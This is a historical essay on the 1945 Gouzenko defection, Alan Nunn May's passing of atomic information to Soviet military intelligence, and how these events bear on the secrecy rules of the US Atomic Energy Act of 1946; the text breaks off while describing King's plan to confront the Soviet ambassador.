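# The Gouzenko spy case and the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

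## Atomic secrets and the plans for sharing them at the end of 1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the United States' nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission and made nearly all information about atomic weapons, atomic power and the materials behind them secret until an official released it. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 20 December 1945 had nearly the opposite aim, which was to spread scientific information. President Harry Truman signed a very different text on 1 August 1946. In February 1946, the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected five months earlier with papers that exposed a spy network run by the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. One of the network's sources was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project. We need to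 know where American policy stood before the news broke to judge whether the spy case reversed the bill's direction or only sped up a change that was already coming.

### The wartime partnership

The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It rested on a discovery in Berlin in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus. Within months, physicists in several countries found that each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and many saw that such a chain reaction might make a bomb. The US Army took over the work from a civilian research office in June 1942 and put General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in charge.

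Scientists began keeping atomic research secret before the Army became involved. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard, an émigré physicist at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues in February 1939 to withhold papers on fission because he feared Germany would use them. One withheld paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got those measurements wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never had enough of it. Civilian science administrators were also the first to impose compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what his own task requires, because they wanted to convince the armed forces that professors could keep a secret. Szilard knew how useful secrecy could be in wartime, but in 1945 he was one of the loudest opponents of continuing it in peacetime.

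Britain had its own atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, which the International Churchill Society (2023) dates from 1941, a year before the American one. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to combine the two projects. Fandom's *Quebec Agreement* recounts that Britain handed over its material and a large team of British and Canadian scientists moved to the United States. Canada did not sign the agreement, but it had a seat on the committee that supervised the work. But Groves kept the Canadians out of anything he considered really important, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013).

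In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, the United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without each other's consent. They set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Researchers could exchange information fully with people working on the same part of the problem in the other country. The design and operation of the large plants involved expensive industrial know-how, and the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing that information case by case.

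The agreement contained much less about the postwar years than the British later wanted. It left the President to set the terms on which Britain could share in any industrial or commercial advantage, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President thought fair. It had no clause continuing the exchange of information in peacetime. Arneson, a State Department official, later wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the agreement's sole object was to finish the weapon as fast as possible during the war.

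A year later, in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park and made a promise for peacetime. In a brief aide-mémoire (a written note of a conversation), they agreed that "full collaboration" on Tube Alloys, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. The commitment was strong, but the two leaders had made it privately, and the Senate had not seen even the Quebec Agreement. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, shows that he sent a photostat by trusted courier.

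### Two kinds of sharing

The Hyde Park paper shows most clearly that "sharing the atomic secret" meant two separate things. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill promised each other continued exchange but rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb as a step toward an international agreement on its control.

Exchange with the wartime partners involved the United States, Britain and Canada, which already held much of the secret. Britain wanted it because it had decided to start an atomic programme at home and needed raw materials and industrial know-how. International control was a far larger idea. It meant placing atomic energy under an international body with powers of inspection or ownership, and it required the participation of the Soviet Union. One could favour either policy without the other, as Roosevelt and Churchill had done, and the two could conflict. Under the Quebec Agreement,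 the United States needed Britain's consent before sharing atomic information with the Soviet Union. In the following months, American negotiators also worried that a new private arrangement with Britain and Canada would, if it became public, damage the United Nations talks on international control.

Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, took up both matters in Washington in November 1945. On the 15th Truman read their joint declaration to reporters at the White House; a photograph at the Truman Library (1945) has McMahon standing among the congressional guests. The three leaders began from the premise that no country could keep a monopoly of the bomb and that no adequate military defence against it existed. They then drew a line between two sorts of knowledge, which the transcript at the Truman Library sets out paragraph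 by paragraph:

| Kind of knowledge | What the three leaders offered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Exchange of information, literature and scientists at once, with any nation | Full reciprocity |
| Detailed industrial know-how | Exchange with other members of the United Nations | Only once "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use existed |

The line existed because plants that make material for power reactors use largely the same methods as plants that make material for bombs, so a government that shared the methods for reactors would also give away much of what was needed for bombs. The leaders asked for a United Nations commission to work out the safeguards, including inspection, and to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. The commission was to work in stages, starting with the exchange of scientists and then a survey of the world's raw materials,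 with each stage building the trust needed for the next.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) draws from the three leaders' statement the lesson that only political bargains, not secrecy, can keep civilian atomic energy apart from military use. That is a fair account of what the leaders hoped to achieve eventually, but they kept the secrecy in place for the time being. They offered at once to share the basic science needed for peaceful atomic energy, which by their own account was already public. The practical knowledge of how to build the plants, which other governments would want more, had to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet designed. The leaders also conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. Still, the offer was in principle open to the Soviet Union, which the statement does not name, on the same terms as to any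 other country.

A day later, on 16 November, the three leaders signed a short memorandum of their own. It said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy between their countries, and it asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend how to bring this about. It did not define the phrase. The Quebec Agreement had used nearly the same words for the joint effort as a whole and for scientific research in particular, but had left the large plants to special arrangements, so there was some support for both a broad reading and a narrow one. Within months the British and American governments disagreed about what the phrase meant.

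### The May–Johnson bill

The United States had no peacetime law on atomic energy, and the War Department planned to propose one. Two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill from a proposal by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who had organised American war research. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) list both lawyers as guests on 19 July 1945, when the government's advisory panel on the bomb reviewed the draft. The bill was therefore well advanced before the public knew that an atomic bomb existed. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky (no connection with the spy Alan Nunn May) and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it on 3 October. The State Department had objected because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

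The May–Johnson bill would have created a commission of part-time members with control over raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. An administrator and a deputy would have held day-to-day power, and serving military officers could have filled both posts. Critics saw this as a way for the Army to regain control. The bill formally provided for civilian control, so McMahon was somewhat unfair to it when he later described the dispute as soldiers against civilians.

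Under the bill, people who broke its security rules could go to prison. The usual figures are ten years and a fine of $10,000, but accounts disagree. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives ten years and $100,000, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives up to five years or up to $100,000. Scientists were alarmed because, under any of these versions, a physicist who discussed his work with the wrong colleague could go to prison for years in peacetime.

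May allowed one day of hearings in the House, on 9 October, and filled it with supporters of the bill, including Groves and Bush. Bush argued that in a world of rival nations, every nation would try to catch up in something as powerful as atomic energy, so the United States needed a strong domestic law immediately. Opponents, including Szilard and the physicist Edward Condon, called the single day an abuse of the legislative process and went to Washington to lobby. May conceded a second day, 18 October, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the project's Chicago laboratory, testified that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

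Scientists from Chicago and from Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, also argued in a petition delivered by Szilard that a commission that writes its own security rules can use them to hide its mistakes, leaving nobody outside able to criticise it. A disagreement about what atomic energy was underlay the complaints. Time magazine reported that scientists thought the bill reflected the Army's view of the atom as first of all a weapon, while they saw it as a frontier of knowledge. They also feared that if the United States guarded the subject like an arsenal, other countries would treat it as one.

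The scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's most eminent figures, found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Most of the opposition came from the laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The opponents quickly organised as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office in Washington and one secretary, and found allies in the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Farm Bureau. Meanwhile, Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a procedural manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate. John Snyder, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman a critical analysis of it, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

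### McMahon's committee and McMahon's bill

Vandenberg tried to set up a joint committee of both houses to take up the subject, but failed. McMahon, a first-term senator, succeeded with a smaller plan for a Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. Wellerstein thinks McMahon saw a chance to make his name. With Condon as adviser, the committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced S. 1717 as a substitute for the May–Johnson bill.

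Sources disagree about who wrote the McMahon bill. A history from the Oak Ridge weapons plant, Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, credits McMahon. The National WWII Museum credits the Special Committee and dates the bill to early January, which is too late, although hearings on it did begin that month. Other accounts name the Senate Military Affairs Committee, which is hard to believe because Johnson, a leading member of that committee, had just sponsored the rival bill. Byron Miller, a government lawyer, is a better candidate. The catalogue entry for AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* lists drafts of legislation among his papers and connects them with Snyder's office, which had turned Truman against the May–Johnson bill. A pro-nuclear blog, Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, calls him one of the people most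 responsible for writing the law. Neither source proves that he wrote the December text. Most likely, McMahon sponsored a bill that staff lawyers, including Miller, had drafted under the strong influence of the scientists' lobby. Wellerstein remarks that it looked like something the scientists would have written.

Scientists had good reason to welcome McMahon's bill. Five full-time commissioners would run atomic energy, and McMahon had left out the provision that let serving officers hold the top posts. Basic science would circulate freely, and related technical information as freely as possible. American physicists could again publish and write to colleagues abroad without risking prison, and the government would apply at home the openness in basic science that Truman had offered the world five weeks earlier. Groves opposed the bill largely because of the same features. He thought its security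 provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he expected full-time posts to put off the most eminent candidates.

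## What Gouzenko's documents showed and what Alan Nunn May had passed on

When McMahon introduced his bill, the Canadian government had held the evidence of Soviet spying for more than three months. Igor Gouzenko, a 26-year-old lieutenant in the Red Army, had carried it out of the Soviet embassy in Ottawa on the evening of 5 September 1945. Since June 1943 he had been cipher clerk to the military attaché, Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, who ran the GRU's agents in Canada. Gouzenko encoded Zabotin's telegrams to Moscow and decoded the replies.

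### The defection

Moscow first ordered Gouzenko home in September 1944. Zabotin persuaded his superiors to let Gouzenko stay, but in August 1945 Moscow recalled him again, along with his wife and small son. In a statement that October, Gouzenko said that two years in Canada had changed his mind about the Soviet system. He had watched an election in which voters could choose between candidates. He had also seen Canadians collect money and supplies for the Soviet Union while his embassy spied on them. The Royal Commission (1946), a Canadian inquiry under two Supreme Court judges, later questioned him and thought him sincere. The recall must have mattered too, since it left him only weeks to act.

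Gouzenko used those weeks to choose which papers to take. He folded over the edges of the ones he wanted and left them in their files, so that he could find them quickly. At about eight in the evening on 5 September he walked out with 109 documents. They included telegrams to and from Moscow, Russian officers' notes on their meetings with agents, and reports that agents had typed or written by hand. Some were pages that Zabotin had torn from his notebook and given to Gouzenko to burn.

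For the next day and a half, Gouzenko could not get anyone to take the documents. The night editor of the *Ottawa Journal* would not take responsibility for the story and sent him to the Department of Justice, where nobody was on duty. He returned there in the morning with his wife and child, waited several hours for the minister, and left without seeing him. He tried the newspaper again, and a reporter suggested that he ask about naturalisation. Senior officials had told the prime minister, Mackenzie King, about him that day, but King did not want to get involved with a defector from an allied embassy.

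That evening Gouzenko noticed two men watching his building at 511 Somerset Street. One of Zabotin's drivers then knocked and called his name, and his son ran noisily across the room. Gouzenko went out by the back balcony and asked his neighbour, an air force non-commissioned officer, to look after the boy if the Russians killed his parents. A woman on the same floor took in the whole family, and the airman cycled off to fetch the police. Two constables agreed to watch the building, and the family were to switch off the bathroom light if they needed help.

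Shortly before midnight, four men from the embassy broke into the Gouzenkos' flat. The constables found one of them, Vitali Pavlov, in a clothes closet. Pavlov was officially the embassy's second secretary, but he also ran Canadian operations for the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. He told the constables that the tenant had given permission and that his group had lost the key, but one constable picked part of the broken lock off the floor. The other three men were Lieutenant-Colonel Rogov, who handled several of the agents; Lieutenant Angelov, who handled Nunn May; and another cipher clerk. All four left while the police inspector was out making inquiries.

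On the morning of 7 September Gouzenko finally reached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who took his documents, heard his story and gave him protection. They later moved him to Camp X, a secret wartime base, where officers from MI5 (the British security service) and the FBI questioned him. The Soviet embassy accused him of stealing money and asked Canada to hand him over for deportation without trial. Pavlov paid five dollars for the damaged door, but the embassy never replied when Canadian officials asked for details of the missing money.

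Almost everything known about the network came from one defector and the papers he brought with him, so the judges tested the papers in several ways. A handwriting expert compared them with messages that Zabotin and two of his officers had left in the guest book of a hunting lodge. Some of the agents admitted writing the reports that Gouzenko had attributed to them. One Russian note described a meeting with an agent in a downpour on 25 August 1945, and Ottawa weather records show by far the heaviest rain of the month that evening. The judges concluded that the documents were authentic, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

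### How the network worked

Zabotin took over an existing network in June 1943. Fred Rose and Sam Carr had been active in an organisation directed from Russia since as early as 1924. By 1945 Rose was the only Communist in the Canadian House of Commons, and Carr was national organiser of the Labour-Progressive Party, as the Communists then called themselves. Both men found recruits and passed on tasks. Zabotin's notes from when he took over listed Harold Gerson, an official in munitions supply, and Raymond Boyer, a chemist at McGill University, under Rose. Carr's group, in Ottawa and Toronto, included Eric Adams, who had worked at the Bank of Canada, and F. W. Poland, an air force intelligence officer.

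Gordon Lunan's group shows the method most clearly. Lunan was an army captain who edited a periodical called *Canadian Affairs*. Rose helped to recruit him, and Rogov, using the name "Jan", then gave him instructions. Lunan passed these on to three men: Durnford Smith and Edward Mazerall, who worked at the National Research Council, and Israel Halperin, a mathematician doing artillery research. A court later cleared Halperin. Lunan was to meet each man separately on the street once a month and hand over the material the same evening. The men's wives were not to know. Zabotin had equipment in his house for photographing documents before he sent them to Moscow.

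Nearly all the agents came through the Communist Party, and most had first attended its study groups. Zabotin needed Moscow's permission to use anyone, and Moscow checked candidates against its own files on foreign Communists. Despite these checks, Soviet information was sometimes wrong. In April 1945, an officer preparing a telegram placed Canada's new atomic plant at Grand'Mère in Quebec, when it was at Chalk River in Ontario.

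The documents covered only Zabotin's network. Pavlov ran a separate network for the NKVD, which Gouzenko believed was larger and older. The Royal Commission found enough evidence to confirm that this second network existed but not enough to identify its agents. An official who read the documents in 1945 could therefore reasonably suspect that other atomic spies were still at work.

### What the other agents supplied

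Very little of what the network collected concerned atomic energy. Smith handed over material on radar, including notes and drawings from a microwave project. Gerson copied descriptions of a gun and a method of filling shells with a mixture of the explosives RDX and TNT. Emma Woikin, a cipher clerk at the Department of External Affairs, copied or summarized telegrams from London. Mazerall claimed that he had chosen information likely to be declassified within months, and the judges found other evidence that supported his claim.

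The officers wanted more. In March 1945 Lunan reported Smith's view that nuclear physics was now the most secret work in the country. Within weeks he had instructions to ask whether Smith could obtain uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in one type of atomic bomb. Lunan also asked Halperin, who said it was "absolutely impossible" to get and refused to put anything in writing. Smith offered to move into uranium work, but one of Zabotin's deputies advised against it. Zabotin himself went to look at the Chalk River plant from a motorboat while visiting a friend nearby.

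These attempts produced rumours and general theory. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Nunn May was the only member of the ring who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets. The 1946 Act had created the committee, and McMahon was its chairman by 1951. The ring mostly collected other things, though newspaper readers in 1946 could easily have imagined a ring of atomic spies.

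### Whether Moscow paid its agents

The agents and the embassy's papers contradict each other about money. Lunan swore that Rogov had often offered him money and that he had never taken it. Mazerall said that nobody had offered him any, and Nunn May insisted that he had not acted for gain. But the Russian officers kept accounts:

| Agent | Payments in the embassy's papers | What the agent said |
|---|---|---|
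| Alan Nunn May | $200 and two bottles of whisky, then $500 | Took "some dollars" against his will |
| Gordon Lunan | $100, then $100 as a present for his wife, then $50 | Took nothing |
| Durnford Smith | $30 through Lunan, then $100 twice from Rogov | According to Lunan, wanted no money |
| Edward Mazerall | $30 through Lunan | Received no offer and no money |
| Sam Carr | At least $850, and $3,000 to bribe a passport official | — |

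The Royal Commission found overwhelming evidence that the agents had first agreed to spy because of their political beliefs. The Soviet officers deliberately didn't mention money at first, probably because an offer would have frightened recruits away. Once an agent was at work, the officers pressed small sums on him, often as "expenses", and asked for signed receipts, which served as accounting records and could also be used for blackmail.

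The agents were paid, but most of them did not begin for the money. Mazerall is the one most likely not to have been paid. The judges found him frank, and since all his dealings went through Lunan, they considered whether Lunan had kept the thirty dollars meant for him. They found Lunan's own denial of being paid less convincing. Some of the sums were not trivial. $100 was a third of what the embassy thought Smith earned in a month, and he actually earned less.

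### Nunn May in Montreal and Chicago

Alan Nunn May was a quiet, well-liked physicist of 34 when the police arrested him. He had studied at Cambridge, taught at King's College London and joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, though he had let his membership lapse by 1940. In the spring of 1942 he joined Britain's Tube Alloys project. Before he left England, he gave a Soviet contact the substance of an American report on whether Germany might build a weapon to spread radioactive material. British security still cleared him, and the Americans accepted the clearance without making their own checks.

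Nunn May moved to the Montreal Laboratory in January 1943, where British and Canadian scientists were designing the heavy-water reactor for Chalk River. He became a senior member of its nuclear physics division. He also sat on two committees that gave him access to secret reports, and colleagues consulted him on problems outside his own work.

His knowledge of the American project came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first reactors and supported the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state. General Groves described the visits in a letter to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper on 12 March 1946, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted. Groves counted three visits but gave dates for four:

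- On 8 January 1944 Nunn May came with twelve other scientists for a first meeting between the two laboratories.
- From 13 to 27 April he worked on a minor experiment at the Argonne reactor site outside the city.
- In late August he returned for several days of talks about the Argonne reactor and the one planned in Canada.
- From 25 September to 30 October he worked with American scientists in what Groves called a "highly secret and important new field", and he wrote a research report with one of them.

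The last stay came around the time Hanford's first reactor started up, at the end of September 1944. The reactor soon lost power because xenon-135, a gas formed by fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. Groves thought Nunn May had probably learned of technical problems at the reactor during this visit. Groves did not name the problems, but xenon is the obvious candidate. Anyone planning a plutonium reactor would have wanted to know about it, because the remedy was to leave room for more uranium than the basic theory required.

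By October 1944 Nunn May had spent more time at Argonne than any other British physicist. Groves did not suspect him but disliked one visitor knowing so much, and in the spring of 1945 he refused him a further one-month visit.

### The report and the telegram of 9 August

Angelov visited Nunn May's flat in Montreal early in 1945. Nunn May said a year later that he had thought hard about whether atomic energy should belong to the United States alone, and had taken the "very painful decision" to pass on general information. He met Angelov several times and found some of the questions "just nonsense", presumably because Angelov did not understand what he had been told to ask. Nunn May gave him a written report on what he knew of atomic research. He also told him a little about the new American anti-aircraft shells, which carried a small radio transmitter and exploded when they came near an aircraft.

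The report has not been published with the case, but on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Zabotin sent Moscow a short summary of information from Nunn May, whose cover name was "Alek". According to the summary, the test in New Mexico had used plutonium and the bomb already dropped on Japan had used uranium-235. It gave the uranium-235 output of the magnetic separation plant at Clinton, Tennessee, as 400 grams a day, and plutonium output as probably twice that. Some of the graphite reactors were planned to run at 250 megawatts, which Zabotin converted into 250 grams of plutonium a day each.

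These figures reveal more than they seem to at first. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. At 400 grams a day, a plant would need 160 days to make that weight:

64,000 g ÷ 400 g per day = 160 days

The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, which would take about eight days to produce at 800 grams a day. If the figures were right, a reader who knew roughly how much material each bomb needed could tell that the United States would have few uranium bombs but could soon build many plutonium bombs. The plutonium estimate was plausible, since Hanford had three reactors, each designed for 250 megawatts, which together would produce 750 grams a day by Zabotin's conversion.

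### Two specks of uranium

Nunn May also handed over two samples. One was uranium slightly enriched in uranium-235. The other was uranium-233, which hardly exists in nature and which scientists make by exposing thorium to neutrons. Both isotopes can sustain a chain reaction. He remembered giving both samples to Angelov at one meeting, but the embassy's papers point to two. Angelov's note of a payment connected with the uranium-235 is dated 12 April 1945, and Zabotin reported the uranium-233 in August.

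| | Uranium-235 sample | Uranium-233 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Slightly enriched oxide in a glass tube | Thin layer of oxide on platinum foil |
| Amount | About 1 milligram | 162 micrograms, or 0.162 milligrams |
| Material for comparison | 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb | About 15 kg for a bare sphere to sustain a chain reaction |
| Samples needed to match it | About 64 million | About 93 million |

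The samples were worthless as material for a weapon. Even the ratios above overstate their value, because they treat the oxide as pure metal and the slightly enriched uranium as bomb material. At the output given in Zabotin's telegram, the Clinton plant made a milligram of uranium-235 in about a fifth of a second.

The samples were useful for measurement. To design a reactor or a bomb, physicists need to know how readily a nucleus splits when a neutron hits it and how many new neutrons come out. A very small sample is enough to measure how readily it splits. The uranium-233 contained roughly 360 million billion atoms. In a stream of 10,000 slow neutrons per square centimetre per second, a modest intensity that a laboratory can get without a reactor, about two of those atoms would split every second, which an instrument can easily count. The thin layer on platinum helped because the fragments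 of a split nucleus can escape from it and reach the detector, while a thicker lump would stop them.

Sir Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, made the same point in court, testifying that the materials would let scientists determine important nuclear data sooner than if they had to prepare the material first. This applied most strongly to the uranium-233. Soviet physicists could already study uranium-235 because ordinary uranium contains some of it, but in 1945 they had no working reactor in which to make uranium-233. The sample also gave them a practical reason to take thorium seriously as a source of nuclear fuel.

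The Russians valued the samples enough that Lieutenant-Colonel Motinov, Zabotin's assistant, flew to Moscow with them. It is hard to believe the story, common in accounts of the case, that radiation from such small quantities gave him painful sores and left him needing blood transfusions for the rest of his life. The uranium-233 gave off about 50,000 alpha particles a second, which a sheet of paper or the outer layer of the skin would stop. It is uncertain where Nunn May got the samples. The Royal Commission thought he might have taken them in Montreal, while the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought Chicago more likely.

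### The missed meeting and the trial

Nunn May was due back in London in September 1945, and the GRU planned to keep him as an agent. Zabotin proposed that he meet a contact in front of the British Museum at eleven at night on 7, 17 or 27 October. Moscow objected that it would be too dark at eleven and moved the meeting to eight. Nunn May was to walk along Great Russell Street with *The Times* under his left arm, and the contact would carry the magazine *Picture Post* and ask him the shortest way to the Strand. Gouzenko's papers contained these arrangements, so the British knew where and when to watch for Nunn May, but he never came.

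On 15 February 1946 Commander Leonard Burt of Scotland Yard questioned Nunn May, who denied everything. Detectives followed him for five days. On 20 February Burt told him the police knew about the missed appointment, and Nunn May replied that he had decided to "wash my hands of the whole business". He then signed a statement, but would not name his contact. He said he had skipped the meeting because secret dealings no longer seemed appropriate. The American government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, in August 1945, and he thought there was a chance of international control of atomic energy.

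The police arrested Nunn May in March 1946. He pleaded not guilty at the first hearing, but on 1 May, at the Central Criminal Court, he pleaded guilty to communicating information in breach of the Official Secrets Act. His lawyer, Gerald Gardiner, compared him to a doctor who believes that a discovery belongs to mankind and not to one country. The Attorney General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, accepted that nobody was calling the Russians enemies, but said the offence lay in giving the information to an unauthorised person. Mr Justice Oliver told Nunn May that he had shown "crass conceit" in deciding such a matter for himself after signing a promise of secrecy, and sentenced him to ten years' penal servitude, of which he served about six and a half.

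Nunn May said he had acted for "the safety of mankind", and he was probably sincere. He took little money, and he stopped when he thought governments were about to share the knowledge openly. But his statement presented his spying as beginning with Angelov's visit to Montreal, although he had already passed information to the Soviet Union from Cambridge. The case also reflected badly on the scientists who wanted more openness, because a physicist had used an argument like theirs to justify breaking the law.

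### Judgements of the damage

The people who assessed the case in 1946 largely agreed that Nunn May knew a good deal about reactors and little about the bomb itself. They differed on how much he had handed over:

| Who judged | When | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | March 1946 | Probably only general knowledge of the bomb, but important facts about Hanford |
| British prosecutors | March and May 1946 | Could save foreign scientists a considerable or substantial period of research |
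| Royal Commission | June 1946 | Considerable help to Soviet research; nobody in Canada knew how to make a bomb |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | April 1951 | Third most damaging of four atomic spies; the four together saved Moscow at least 18 months |

Before the Canadian judges had finished, Groves listed what Nunn May could have given away, including most of the research at Argonne in 1944 and early 1945 and some of the engineering problems at Hanford. He thought Nunn May could have passed on only "a very limited amount" of information about the materials in the bombs and the rate of production. Groves had approved the Chicago visits himself, which gave him a reason to understate the loss, but he also wanted stricter secrecy than McMahon was offering, and a large loss would have strengthened his case.

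The British prosecutors and the Canadian judges had Nunn May's own statement to work from. John Cockcroft, the physicist who had directed the Montreal Laboratory, helped the judges assess the information. They had no doubt that it was important, but admitted that they could not tell how much he had handed over.

That gap explains most of the difference between 1946 and 1951. Nunn May claimed that he had reported on atomic research "as known to me" and that most of the report was already published or soon would be. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that he knew far more than anyone had published even by 1951, so one of the claims had to be false. It argued that it was prudent to assume he had told the Russians nearly everything of importance. That assumption is sensible for a security officer deciding what to protect, but it is weak evidence of what happened. Nunn May may have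 meant only a general survey, in which case both claims could be roughly true.

The telegram of 9 August provides some independent evidence that counts partly against Nunn May. Its production figures went beyond the general science that Washington was about to publish and concerned the size of the American arsenal, which remained secret. But the telegram does not explain how to build a bomb.

The committee's estimate of 18 months covers the time that four men together saved the Soviet Union, and it gave no separate estimate for Nunn May. One of the four, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the East, but there was no proof that he had spied before then. The committee attributed by far the greatest share to Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist at Los Alamos whose spying was still unknown to the public in 1946. It ranked Nunn May behind Pontecorvo and ahead of David Greenglass, an army machinist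 at Los Alamos, but called the order of those three "particularly speculative".

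## How the case was kept quiet for five months and then became public

By mid-September 1945 the governments in Ottawa, London and Washington all knew about the spy network, but none of them told the public until February 1946. Most of Mackenzie King's own cabinet did not know either. The secrecy did little to deceive Moscow, because Kim Philby, who ran counter-espionage against the Soviet Union at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was himself a Soviet agent and soon reported that the Canadians had Gouzenko.

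### King's fear for the atomic talks

King heard about Gouzenko on the morning of 6 September, just before opening a new session of Parliament. In a diary entry that the writer Jamie Bradburn quotes, he wrote that the news was "like a bomb on top of everything". The foreign ministers of the wartime allies were to meet in London five days later, and King did not want a scandal to upset the meeting.

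Even after the police had taken Gouzenko in, King behaved as though nothing had happened. According to Legion Magazine, he met the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, at a garden party on the night Zarubin submitted his demand for Gouzenko. When they met again on 10 September, King did not mention Gouzenko. The police sent out a bogus nationwide bulletin describing the missing family. Canadian and British diplomats in Ottawa kept using ciphers that the Russians might have broken, because changing them would have revealed the investigation. Officials moved Emma Woikin from ciphers to passports without telling her why.

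King also hoped to bring the Soviet Union into talks on controlling atomic weapons. *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* (Molinaro, 2017), a study based on MI5 files, finds that he wanted to keep relations as cordial as possible until those talks. According to TIME, King told the House of Commons in December that the atomic secret must be shared and that countries would have to give up some of their sovereignty. He had known about the spying for three months by then. Truman and Attlee also knew about it when they joined him on 15 November in offering scientific exchange to every nation. Learning about the network had not by itself made any of the three leaders abandon sharing as a public policy.

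British officials worried more about the Americans. Britain had been responsible for vetting Nunn May, and on 9 September Malcolm MacDonald, the British High Commissioner in Ottawa, warned London to expect American criticism if the leaks were as serious as they looked. On 25 September William Stephenson, who ran Britain's wartime intelligence office in New York, suggested that the American and British leaders use the case to bargain with Stalin, offering their silence if he stopped the spying. Two days later he suggested publishing everything to discredit the Communist parties, though he admitted this could gravely damage the chances of a world security organisation.

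King saw Truman on 30 September. Molinaro dates the meeting to 1 October, but on that day Stephenson telegraphed London that the two men had met "yesterday". Truman asked for time to think and said only that the three governments must act together. Within a week he let the British know that he would accept Nunn May's arrest if security urgently required it, but would much rather wait. His Secretary of State, James Byrnes, feared that the Russians would call the case a fabrication and connect it with the foreign ministers' meeting.

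Stephenson also reported that King now saw the case as a "Heaven sent opportunity" to warn the world. Stephenson had been pressing that view himself, and King's conduct over the next four months doesn't fit it, so Stephenson may have heard more agreement than King intended.

### Weak evidence and postponed arrests

All three governments also lacked evidence that would stand up in court. Gouzenko had never met the agents, his papers used cover names, and a judge might treat him as an accomplice. MI5 wanted a witness or a confession before it charged Nunn May. The plan was to arrest him at the meeting outside the British Museum on 7 October only if he plainly handed over a top secret document, which the British thought very unlikely.

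Canada had a legal power that Britain and the United States lacked. On 6 October, while King was at sea on his way to England, his ministers used their wartime powers to pass a secret order, P.C. 6444. It allowed the acting prime minister or the minister of justice to detain and question suspects without charging them. The next day they signed orders for 18 people. MI5 came to think that questioning the Canadian suspects was the best way to get evidence against Nunn May, so the British needed King to act.

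King and Attlee agreed that there should be arrests, but with as little publicity as possible, and MI5 thought quiet arrests were impossible. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained to Attlee on 27 October that they were treating the suspects "too tenderly". The arrest date moved four times:

| Date in view | Why nothing happened |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Neither Nunn May nor his contact came to the British Museum |
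| 18 October | King and Attlee put off the decision until they could meet Truman in November |
| Week of 26 November | The FBI asked for time to follow up Elizabeth Bentley's information |
| Early December | King preferred a private protest to the Soviet ambassador |

Bentley, an American who had run a large group of Soviet sources in the United States, went to the FBI on 7 November and began to name them. A week later King, Truman and Attlee, who were in Washington for the atomic talks, tentatively agreed to simultaneous arrests in all three countries. The FBI then asked them to wait. Philby told Moscow about Bentley too, the Russians suspended their work in the United States, and FBI agents who followed the people she had named saw nothing they could use in court. By 28 November the FBI had told its allies that Canada could go ahead. Bentley's disclosures explain why nobody made arrests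 in November, but not why the delay lasted another two months.

### King's plan to confront the ambassador

By the end of November King had turned against arrests. Canada would probably have to make them alone, he had legal advice that prosecutions might fail, and one of the suspects, Fred Rose, sat in the House of Commons. Zarubin was about to go home. King decided to see him on 4 December, tell him what Canada knew and ask him to withdraw the embassy staff involved. Government departments would question the civil servants themselves.

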